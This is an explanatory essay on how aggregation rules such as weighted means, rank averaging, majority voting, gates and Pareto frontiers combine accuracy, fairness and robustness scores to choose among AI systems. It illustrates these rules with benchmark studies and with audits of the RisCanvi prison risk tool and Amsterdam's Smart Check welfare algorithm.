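A company that has scored several systems on accuracy, reproducibility, robustness and fairness still has to choose one of them, or none. An aggregation rule turns the scores into one score, ranking or verdict. The choice of rule matters when the criteria favor different systems, which is common. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared four types of classifier on eight datasets and found that none did well on everything. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most accurate on seven datasets but usually among the worst on balanced accuracy.

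### One table, four winners

The four systems below are invented. Suppose the company considers accuracy twice as important as each of the other criteria.

| System | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness ratio | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 6 points |
| B | 88% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 3 points |
| C | 90% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 9 points |
| D | 84% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 5 points |

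Four common rules choose four different systems, and a fifth doesn't choose at all.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.858 | A |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | B |
| Pairwise majority (rivals beaten) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | C |
| Gates, then accuracy | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | D |
| Pareto frontier | On it | On it | On it | On it | None |

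**Weighted mean.** Accuracy gets 40% of the weight and the other criteria get 20% each. Subtracting the fairness gap from 1 turns it into a score, so A's mean is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.2 × (0.96 + 0.84 + 0.94) = 0.872. A is the least accurate and least robust system, but its high consistency makes up for both. The rule assumes that 0.1 on one scale is comparable with 0.1 on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to AI benchmarks, notes that averaging treats all metrics as homogeneous.

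The result here depends on that assumption. The systems differ by 31 points in consistency but only 6 in their fairness gaps, so consistency has more influence than its 20% weight suggests. If the evaluator keeps the same weights but rescales every criterion so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, the means become 0.30 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.42 for D, and A falls from first place to last.

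B has the best **average rank** because it is second on accuracy and robustness, third on consistency and first on fairness. With this rule, the measures' units don't affect the result, but moving up one place counts the same whether the systems differ by 0.01 or 0.30.

**Pairwise majority** compares systems two at a time, giving accuracy two votes and every other criterion one. C leads on accuracy and robustness, so it beats every rival by three votes to two. It would still win if its fairness gap were 40 points, because the size of a loss on any criterion doesn't affect the vote.

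A **gate** is a threshold that a system must meet on one measure, however well it scores on the others. Suppose the company requires 80% accuracy, a consistency of 0.75, a robustness ratio of 0.80 and a fairness gap of at most 8 points. B and C fail on consistency, and C also fails on fairness. A and D pass every gate, and D wins because it is more accurate. This method doesn't require converting the scores to a common unit, but someone has to justify each threshold.

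**The Pareto frontier.** All four of these systems are on the frontier, because in every pair, each is better than the other on at least one criterion. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, defend leaving such pairs unranked, because a forced ranking hides that each system is better at something. They repeat the comparison on many tests and look for the most typical partial ranking.

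### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem also applies to evaluation if the criteria are the voters and the systems are the candidates. With at least two criteria and three systems, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all five of these:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
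- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every criterion ranks one system above another, so does the result.
- No single criterion always determines the result.
- The order of two systems depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

Average rank breaks the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a fifth system, E, has 89% accuracy, a consistency of 0.63, a robustness ratio of 0.93 and a fairness gap of 10 points. C is better than E on every criterion, so nobody would choose E over C. But E comes between C and B on accuracy and robustness, which worsens B's average rank from 2.0 to 2.6 while C's stays at 2.2, so C now wins. A developer could exploit this by entering a slightly worse version of its own system.

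Pairwise majority passes that test but can produce cycles. Ranking by accuracy alone avoids both problems by letting one criterion decide the order, and the Pareto frontier avoids them by leaving some systems unranked. The theorem doesn't cover the weighted mean or fixed gates, because they use the scores themselves rather than just the rankings. Under either rule, adding E can't change the order of B and C as long as the scales and thresholds stay fixed. If each scale were reset to run from the worst system's score to the best, adding a system could again change the order of the others.

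### How often rankings break down

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in HELM's results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects. The table shows a cycle they found in one of the subjects, formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
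| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

If shorter answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three criteria, so a majority vote across the criteria produces no winner.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six measures, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that they are typical. In a broader test of 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rate was 81% for combinations with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

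They also tested average rank by taking the 15 most accurate models in each subject and adding one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original models changed places. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank on speed.

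Arrow's theorem assumes a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real criteria may never produce the ones that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, though two of them do so only when the number of criteria is odd.

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the systems fit along one line, such as from small to large, so that each criterion has a best point on it and systems rank lower the farther they are from that point in either direction.
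- **Group-separable rankings:** within any set of three or more systems, all the criteria agree that some group belongs entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-agreement:** any two criteria disagree about the order of at most one pair of systems.

The rankings can fit one of these patterns even when each criterion favors a different system. On questions about human aging, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, an older version gave the shortest answers and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. These rankings are single-peaked when the systems are ordered with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and the older GPT-4 beat each of the other two systems on two of the three criteria.

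The patterns guarantee a consistent ranking, but one can exist without them. The next table shows how often each result occurred in three collections of tests. PMLB and OpenML contain datasets for comparing classifiers.

| Collection | Criteria | At least one pattern | Consistent full ranking | One system beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, time, length | 65% of 4,731 cases | 81% | 84% |
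| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 27% of 63 datasets | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, prediction time | 5% of 80 datasets | 50% | 76% |

The PMLB results are the most relevant to a joint evaluation. They are encouraging because a company that needs only one system can usually find a majority winner. But all three PMLB criteria concern accuracy or its robustness, and none of the three collections included a fairness criterion.

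When no system beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. The company then chooses from this shortlist according to its main priority.

A ranking is most likely to be consistent when the criteria order the models similarly. With three measures of accuracy, almost every combination in the MMLU data was single-peaked, compared with 40% for one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) had found a related trade-off by treating tasks, rather than criteria, as voters. It measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the rankings differed between tasks, and its sensitivity by how far the overall ranking could move after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding random labels to a task or more models to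 the comparison.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 across benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those that combine rankings. The second group included HELM's rankings for accuracy, robustness and fairness. In more than half of that group, adding other models could move at least one leading model by at least half the available places. These are worst cases, because a program searched for the most disruptive changes, and ordinary additions would usually have less effect.

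A joint evaluation uses several criteria because they can rank systems differently, so some instability in the ranking comes from measuring different things. If all four criteria always gave the same ranking, one would be enough to choose a system.

Rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them by training on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach the top of a leaderboard. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, a typical model would have to be trained on 13 under the arithmetic mean, 12 under pairwise majority and 22 under mean win rate, which usually gives the same order as average rank. Mean win rate is therefore the hardest of these rules to manipulate this way, although it is the easiest to upset by adding models.

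### A single responsibility score

*RAISE* (Nguyen and Do, 2025) combines 21 measures into scores for explainability, fairness, sustainability and robustness, then averages the four into a Responsibility Score. Sustainability covers carbon emissions and the amount of computing a model needs. The average excludes accuracy, and the researchers trained the models to similar predictive performance so that accuracy wouldn't drive the comparison. The table shows their results for three neural networks that predicted income from census data. The last row gives the average without sustainability.

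| Score | Simple network | Residual network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.462 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Fairness | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| Sustainability | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.458 |
| Robustness | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Responsibility Score | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.713 |
| Average without sustainability | 0.793 | 0.831 | 0.798 |

The transformer has by far the lowest overall score, but it moves up to second if sustainability is left out. Fairness and robustness each have a quarter of the weight but almost no effect on the comparison, because the three models' scores on them are nearly equal.

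The sustainability score also depends on which models are in the comparison. It divides each model's resource use by the largest value in the study and gives lower use a higher score, so the model with the most parameters scores zero on that measure. Adding a model with twice as many parameters would raise the first model's score to 0.5, even though its size had not changed.

Averaging can hide a serious problem within one criterion as well. On a set of German credit records, the simple network had a fairness score of 0.90 even though its false positive rates for men and women differed by 33 points. Its gaps in accuracy, precision and true positive rate were all below 5 points, which kept the score high. The published fairness scores match the average of these four gaps and leave out two measures that the paper lists, statistical parity and equalized odds. The test set had only 200 people,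 so the 33-point gap is uncertain, but a reader should know about it before relying on the 0.90.

Nguyen and Do offer the single number as a summary but consider the profile of four scores more informative. A profile lets readers apply their own priorities, though they still have to make the decision themselves.

### Comparing whole frontiers

Many systems have a setting that trades accuracy against fairness, such as a separate cut-off for each group. Comparing two such systems at one setting each can be misleading, since one may be better at that setting and worse at most others. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) compares systems across the full range of trade-offs each can achieve.

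Their main measure is hypervolume, the share of all possible score combinations that at least one of the system's settings matches or beats on every criterion. Suppose accuracy and fairness both run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A system with one setting, which scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for fairness, has a hypervolume of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second setting, with 0.4 for accuracy and 0.7 for fairness, adds 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.12, for a total of 0.36. Hypervolume is an area in this example and becomes a volume with more criteria.

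Four other measures cover the number of settings on the system's own frontier, their share of all its settings, how evenly those on the frontier are spaced and how wide a range they span. A radar chart shows all five measures, and the area inside the plotted shape is an overall score.

That area can rank systems differently from hypervolume, the main measure. In one simulation, a system with a single fixed setting had a hypervolume of 0.24, while an adjustable system had 0.09. But the adjustable system had more settings on its frontier, and its area on the chart was 0.43, compared with 0.12 for the fixed system. Özbulak and colleagues call the adjustable system better overall, although they also describe hypervolume as the more reliable measure. A company that will use only one setting gains little from having several poor ones to choose from.

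The area also depends on the order of the chart's axes, because it is calculated by multiplying neighboring scores. Moving the hypervolume axis between the axis for the number of settings and the axis for their spacing would reduce the adjustable system's area from 0.43 to 0.31 without changing any score.

The two measures agreed in tests on real medical images. The researchers compared two systems on photographs of the retina, assessing both diagnostic performance and fairness between obese and non-obese patients. One system had the higher hypervolume (0.70 against 0.64) and the larger area (0.44 against 0.40). The hospital would still have to choose a setting on that system's frontier.

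### Criteria that cannot be traded

Some people object to any rule that lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, make this argument about three conditions for relying on an AI system's answers. The system has to communicate its limits, let users check and challenge its answers, and avoid treating some people's knowledge as less credible. They call the conditions non-fungible, meaning that if one falls below its threshold, doing better on the others can't make up for it. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that different kinds of value can't be reduced to a single scale.

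They reason that each failure leaves a different defect. Clearer warnings about uncertainty don't correct a system that gives less credit to what some users know. The same reasoning applies to fairness gaps. When a hospital's model misses urgent letters from one group more often, higher accuracy for everyone else doesn't help the patients whose letters it missed, but an average treats one person's gain as if it made up for another's loss.

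Rabanser and colleagues kept rule violations out of their reliability average for a similar reason. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines an average with a gate. It calculates a weighted sum of ten scores but caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. With equal weights, an agent that scored 95 on nine measures and 20 on security would total 87.5, which the cap reduces to 30.

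One reply is that nobody can avoid trading one criterion against another, because every choice between systems implies weights. A company that chooses B over C gives up 2 points of accuracy and 0.05 of robustness in exchange for 0.05 more consistency and a fairness gap 6 points smaller. It has judged the gains to be worth more than the losses, whether or not it wrote down any weights. Writing the weights down at least lets other people criticize them.

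Gates involve such judgments too. Raising an *AgentAudit* security score from 29.9 to 30 would avoid the cap, so a difference of 0.1 could add more than 50 points to the overall score. Few people would defend that as a measure of how much security matters. A stricter threshold for consistency may also exclude the most accurate system.

Choices do reveal priorities, as the reply says, but a weighted mean can't always express them. In the example, A or B has a higher mean than D whatever the weights. This is because adding a third of each of A's scores to two thirds of each of B's gives 85.7% accuracy, a consistency of 0.787, a robustness ratio of 0.88 and a fairness gap of 4 points, which is at least as good as D on every criterion. Yet a company that needs reasonable consistency and wants the most accurate system that provides it has good reason to choose D.

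The case for gates is strongest when an organization can reject every system. If none is consistent enough for medical use, a hospital can keep its current procedure, whereas choosing the highest average score would always select a system. But the current procedure may be worse than all the systems on the criterion they failed, so the hospital should score it on the same cases. Rejecting a system with a 9-point fairness gap does not make decisions fairer if the staff it would replace have a 15-point gap.

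Many decisions can use both methods, with gates to reject systems for failures that nothing else could make up for, and weights to choose among the systems that pass. Geometric averages are a compromise, because they penalize uneven scores without a sharp cut-off. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric average is 0.3. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, found that switching between the two averages most affected some countries in the middle of the ranking.

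### Testing whether the verdict holds

An evaluator can test a verdict by finding how much the weights would have to change to alter it. In the example, the evaluator can vary the weight on accuracy and divide the rest equally among the other three criteria.

| Weight on accuracy | Highest weighted mean |
|---|---|
| Below about 45% | A |
| About 45% to 50% | B |
| Above 50% | C |

The company's 40% weight on accuracy is close to the first boundary, so a slightly higher weight would change the choice from A. People who would give accuracy 10% or 40% can agree on A, but someone who would give it 55% would choose differently.

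The same method works for gates. With the other thresholds fixed, the company would choose B if the minimum consistency were 0.70 or lower, D if it were above 0.70 and up to 0.78, and A if it were above 0.78 and up to 0.96. Measurement error can change the choice near these boundaries. If D's true consistency is 0.78 and the standard error is 0.03, D has about a 16% chance of scoring below the 0.75 gate. The evaluator should therefore repeat the whole decision on resampled cases and count how often each system wins. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions, the original majority winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

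Rankings on published leaderboards often change little when the weights change. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run online stores, gives business results 70% of the weight, reliability 20% and continuity 10%. Doubling reliability's weight to 40% at the expense of business results only swapped the models in fifth and sixth place. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, tripling the weight of any one category moved no model by more than one place.

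This stability partly reflects agreement among the criteria. In *StoreBench*, the model that ranked first on business results alone also ranked first under the other weightings. Weights matter more when a model's scores are uneven. GPT-4o, for example, ranged from first to fourteenth in aiXamine's reweighting.

Equal weights need testing as well. *FinTrace* (2026), which evaluates how language models use financial tools, averages nine metrics equally. Six of them come from a language model judge, so the judge's grades have 67% of the weight. *FinTrace* recalculated the ranking in three ways: with equal weight for each family of metrics, with each metric left out in turn, and with medians instead of means. It concluded that the judge's extra weight did not explain the ranking. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, recommends trying at least three sets of weights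 and reporting every change in the ranking.

### Who sets the weights

Developers often set the weights because they design the tests, but they have an interest in the result. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that weights and aggregation rules depend on the context and the designer. It argues that developers should declare and justify them in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare trade-offs between providers and over time. Requiring developers to declare the weights before testing would prevent them from seeing the results first and then choosing weights that favor their own system.

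Professionals who use a system know which mistakes are serious in their work. *BankerToolBench* required at least four experienced bankers from several institutions to agree on each task's criteria and weights. Their agreement is a reasonable basis for judging a spreadsheet or a presentation, but less so for a lending model, because wrongly rejecting an applicant harms the applicant, not the bankers.

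*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) criticizes plain averages for ignoring what users care about and proposes basing the score on samples of their preferences. This allows for disagreement among users, but the result depends on whose preferences the evaluator samples. Surveying hospital managers could lead to a different choice of system than surveying patients. Combining the two groups' rankings doesn't avoid the problem, because Arrow's theorem applies to people as well as to criteria.

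Responsibility for the decision can be divided according to who bears the consequences. Where people can't refuse to be assessed, as in courts and public services, a public body that answers to them has a better claim to set the minimum standards than the developer or buyer. In some cases the law already sets them. The organization using the system can then choose weights for the remaining trade-offs and publish its reasons. The evaluator's job is to report the separate scores and show which weights and thresholds would change the choice.

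## Evaluating systems already in use

Tests on past cases help an organization choose a system, but some problems only appear once staff start using it. Outcomes may take years to arrive, people may overrule the scores, and the developer may change the software. Outside evaluators have shown how much these problems matter by closely examining two public systems: RisCanvi, the risk tool in Catalan prisons, and Smart Check, a welfare algorithm that Amsterdam tried out in 2023.

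### RisCanvi and a proposed replacement

RisCanvi uses risk factors such as education, drug use and the age at which a prisoner first committed a crime to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. It rates the risk as low, medium or high. Prison staff consider this rating when they prepare parole reports for judges or review a prisoner's conditions.

Singh and Castillo built a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffenders if they committed a crime within five years of release and went back to prison for it. They trained new models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 releases of 2019, of which 29% were followed by reoffending. The table compares RisCanvi with CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and with the rule Singh and Castillo propose. An earlier audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), had recommended replacing RisCanvi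 with CatBoost.

| Measure on the 2019 releases | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap between groups in false positive rate | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap between groups in false negative rate | 15.0 points | 5.4 points | 5.9 points |

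RisCanvi has the highest accuracy even though it misses 84% of reoffenders. A rule that classified everyone as low-risk would have been correct about 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight, and on that measure RisCanvi is only five points better than guessing.

On plain accuracy, RisCanvi leads the proposed rule by 0.3 points, which keeps it on the Pareto frontier, although this lead is smaller than the sampling error of about one point. The finding that RisCanvi was below the frontier therefore depends on using balanced accuracy.

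The next table makes the error rates easier to compare by applying them to 1,000 released people, about 295 of whom reoffend.

| Per 1,000 people released | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 46 | 259 | 203 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 37 | 329 | 196 |

The proposed rule catches 157 more reoffenders than RisCanvi but wrongly flags 159 more people, so their accuracy is almost the same. Someone who thinks a missed reoffender is worse than a wrong flag would prefer the new rule, while someone who thinks the opposite would keep RisCanvi, at least until they had compared the two at similar cut-offs.

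Much of the difference comes from each system's cut-off. RisCanvi flags about 8% of people and the proposed rule about 40%. Dribia Data Research estimated that CatBoost could catch roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the people who reoffend or break rules in prison without raising the false positive rate. On the 2019 releases, a gain of that size would raise the share of reoffenders caught from 16% to 26–36%. Reaching the proposed rule's 69% would probably require flagging many more people.

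### Choosing among 78 models

The proposed rule uses 78 scoring systems, each of which adds whole-number points for a prisoner's risk factors. A program first searched for the points that gave the lowest balanced error. It allowed no negative points, so progress such as completing an education course can't raise someone's score. It then searched for models with the smallest error-rate gaps by age, sex and nationality, considering only those with a balanced error within one percentage point of the lowest it had found. Singh and Castillo repeated the search with ten random seeds and kept every model that came close to the best on fairness.

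Two randomly chosen models from this set agree about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agree about nearly 70% of people. Models with about 65% accuracy could agree only 54% of the time if their mistakes were spread evenly across people, but these models tend to make the same mistakes and disagree mainly about people close to the cut-off. Their predictions are much less arbitrary than those of the COMPAS models described earlier. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements they set, such as similar fairness gaps, may have narrowed the range of possible predictions.

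To settle the remaining disagreements, they give each person the lowest score from any of the 78 models, so the rule flags someone only if every model does. They defend this with the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. A prisoner usually can't see the scoring rule or find out that an equally good model would have given a lower score, so the lowest-score rule gives them the result of a successful appeal without their having to file one.

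The rule has drawbacks for both public safety and prisoners. Compared with a single scoring system chosen for balanced accuracy alone, it lowers the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raises the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. Although it gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, its false positive rate is still more than five times RisCanvi's 5.2%. If Catalonia adopted the rule without changing how staff use the scores, many more people who would not have reoffended could be refused parole.

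The models' tendency to flag too many people may come partly from their training data. It takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended, so for releases from 2015 to 2018 the training data contained only reoffenders. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Singh and Castillo say this helps explain why choosing the lowest score improved the results. With more balanced training data, the same rule might miss too many reoffenders.

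The number of models also affects how lenient the rule is, because adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it. An agency that adopted the rule would need to fix the set of models in advance.

The 0.5-point gap in false positive rates is also an uncertain estimate. Women make up under 4% of the full dataset, which suggests that only about 70 were released in the test year. If about 45 of them did not reoffend, the standard error of their false positive rate would be around 7 points. The small gap is encouraging, but one year of releases is too little data to establish that the true gap is close to zero.

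### Two audits with different verdicts

Two organizations had audited RisCanvi before this study. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reported that the auditing company Eticas used data on 3,600 people released in 2015 and interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable and that many of the staff who worked with it didn't trust it. Dribia, which had justice ministry data for 2015 to 2020, found no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version of the tool, but it found more errors for foreigners in a shorter screening version.

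The choice of measure can also change whether a tool is judged fair. Dribia Data Research accepted a difference between groups if the ratio was below 1.2, while Singh and Castillo subtracted one rate from the other and found a 15-point gap in false negative rates. A tool with false negative rates of 76% for one group and 91% for another would have the same 15-point gap, but its ratio would be just under 1.2.

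Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the original development of RisCanvi, objected that the tool had changed since 2015. From 2016 it distinguished between more types of reoffending, which he believes led it to wrongly flag fewer people. The Eticas audit may therefore describe a version that prisons no longer used.

### Smart Check before the pilot

Amsterdam wanted to use an algorithm called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit people's homes, so an unnecessary investigation can be distressing even if the applicant gets the benefit. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

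Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. Its technical companion, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives results from tests that the journalists designed and city officials ran on confidential records. The table shows the original model's results by nationality.

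| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

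The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard, but it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed none.

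Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions as a baseline. The original model and the caseworkers favored opposite groups, so the city reweighted the training data by nationality. The next table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

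| Comparison | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model before the pilot | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Nearly equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting had side effects that the city's main measure didn't capture. The share of flags that were wrong became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

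Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public on the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did. The page still contains these claims, although it now lists the system as out of use.

### What changed in live use

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the system led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The cut-off was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off could have led to fewer flags, but it's harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

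The city gives a more favorable summary on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle from the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city without caseworker decisions from the same period for comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center story, however, a person also reviewed each application.

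The sample of 1,600 applications was also small for a test of bias. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. The gap of 2.2 points would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points with a standard error of 2.1 points, which is stronger evidence of bias.

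The results are also hard to reproduce. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data. Some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding error, though the overall findings were the same.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project team had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

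No test can provide certainty, but with enough data, a test can show whether the gap between groups is below an acceptable maximum. Even if a test found that the model wrongly flagged exactly 10% of people in each of two groups, the city would need about 1,730 applications from each group, more than the pilot had in total, to be 95% confident that the true gap was below 2 percentage points.

Some critics thought that better testing could not have saved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that balancing the results by nationality could still leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off. He also argued that the city hadn't shown the system was useful enough to justify the risk. The Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, opposed the pilot in 2022. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate because only about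 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response to the council's criticism, the city removed age and some other variables.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory but didn't see that as a reason to automate it. As of the 2025 story, Amsterdam had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers, so residents couldn't tell whether ending the pilot had made the process fairer.

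### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In late 2026, an evaluator can measure complete five-year outcomes only for people who left prison by late 2021. The prison population may have changed since then. In Singh and Castillo's data, 44% of people released between 2010 and 2014 reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. A tool whose risk estimates were right for the earlier group would overestimate the later group's risk on average.

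Most people who reoffend do so within a year of release, so an evaluator can get an early warning by comparing one-year figures for people released in different years. These figures are provisional because they miss later crimes and because court delays can postpone a return to prison.

If a city investigates only the applications that a model flags, it never learns the outcomes of the rest, so it can count the wrong flags but not the problems the model missed. It can estimate the missed problems by investigating a random sample of the unflagged applications. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 applications and 50 of those contain errors. The city checks 90 of the remaining 900 at random and finds errors in three, which suggests that the model missed about 30 in total. The estimated false negative rate is 30/80, or 38%, but with only three errors in the sample, the true rate could be from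 about 11% to 63%.

Random checks burden the people who undergo them, so the city should use the least intrusive check that can reveal an error. Random checks also provide better training data, because a model trained only on past investigations can repeat the investigators' choices.

An intervention can also change the outcome. If a high RisCanvi score leads to treatment that stops someone from reoffending, the records will show a false positive, even though the person might have reoffended without treatment. Comparing similar people who did and didn't receive the treatment can help separate the score's accuracy from the treatment's effect.

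### Human decisions and silent updates

People may use scores in ways that create or remove a fairness gap. Suppose a tool flags 20% of each of two groups, but staff overturn 10% of the flags in one group and 40% in the other. The final rates are 18% and 12%, and an evaluator who tested only the tool would miss this 6-point gap. The organization should record the score, the staff member's decision and the reason for any change. Others may still ignore the change. Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors used high RisCanvi scores to oppose parole after prison staff had lowered them.

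*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how missing records limit an evaluation. The hiring audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. Staff chose search terms, a commercial platform returned profiles, and staff then chose a shortlist. Nobody recorded the search terms, the candidates the search left out or the reasons for each choice, and the vendor didn't disclose how its search worked. The audit could measure differences between groups, but it couldn't fully separate the effects of the software from those of staff decisions.

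The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the result of a single audit would have depended on the year. Even when overall rates are similar, a gap can remain in part of the process. For jobs with mid-level salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 79% of men's.

A developer may also change a system without telling the people who rely on it. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid after the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, and that the organization should retest any affected part. To do so, the organization must know what changed. Dribia found that RisCanvi's code was undocumented and that any modification depended on one outside consultant.

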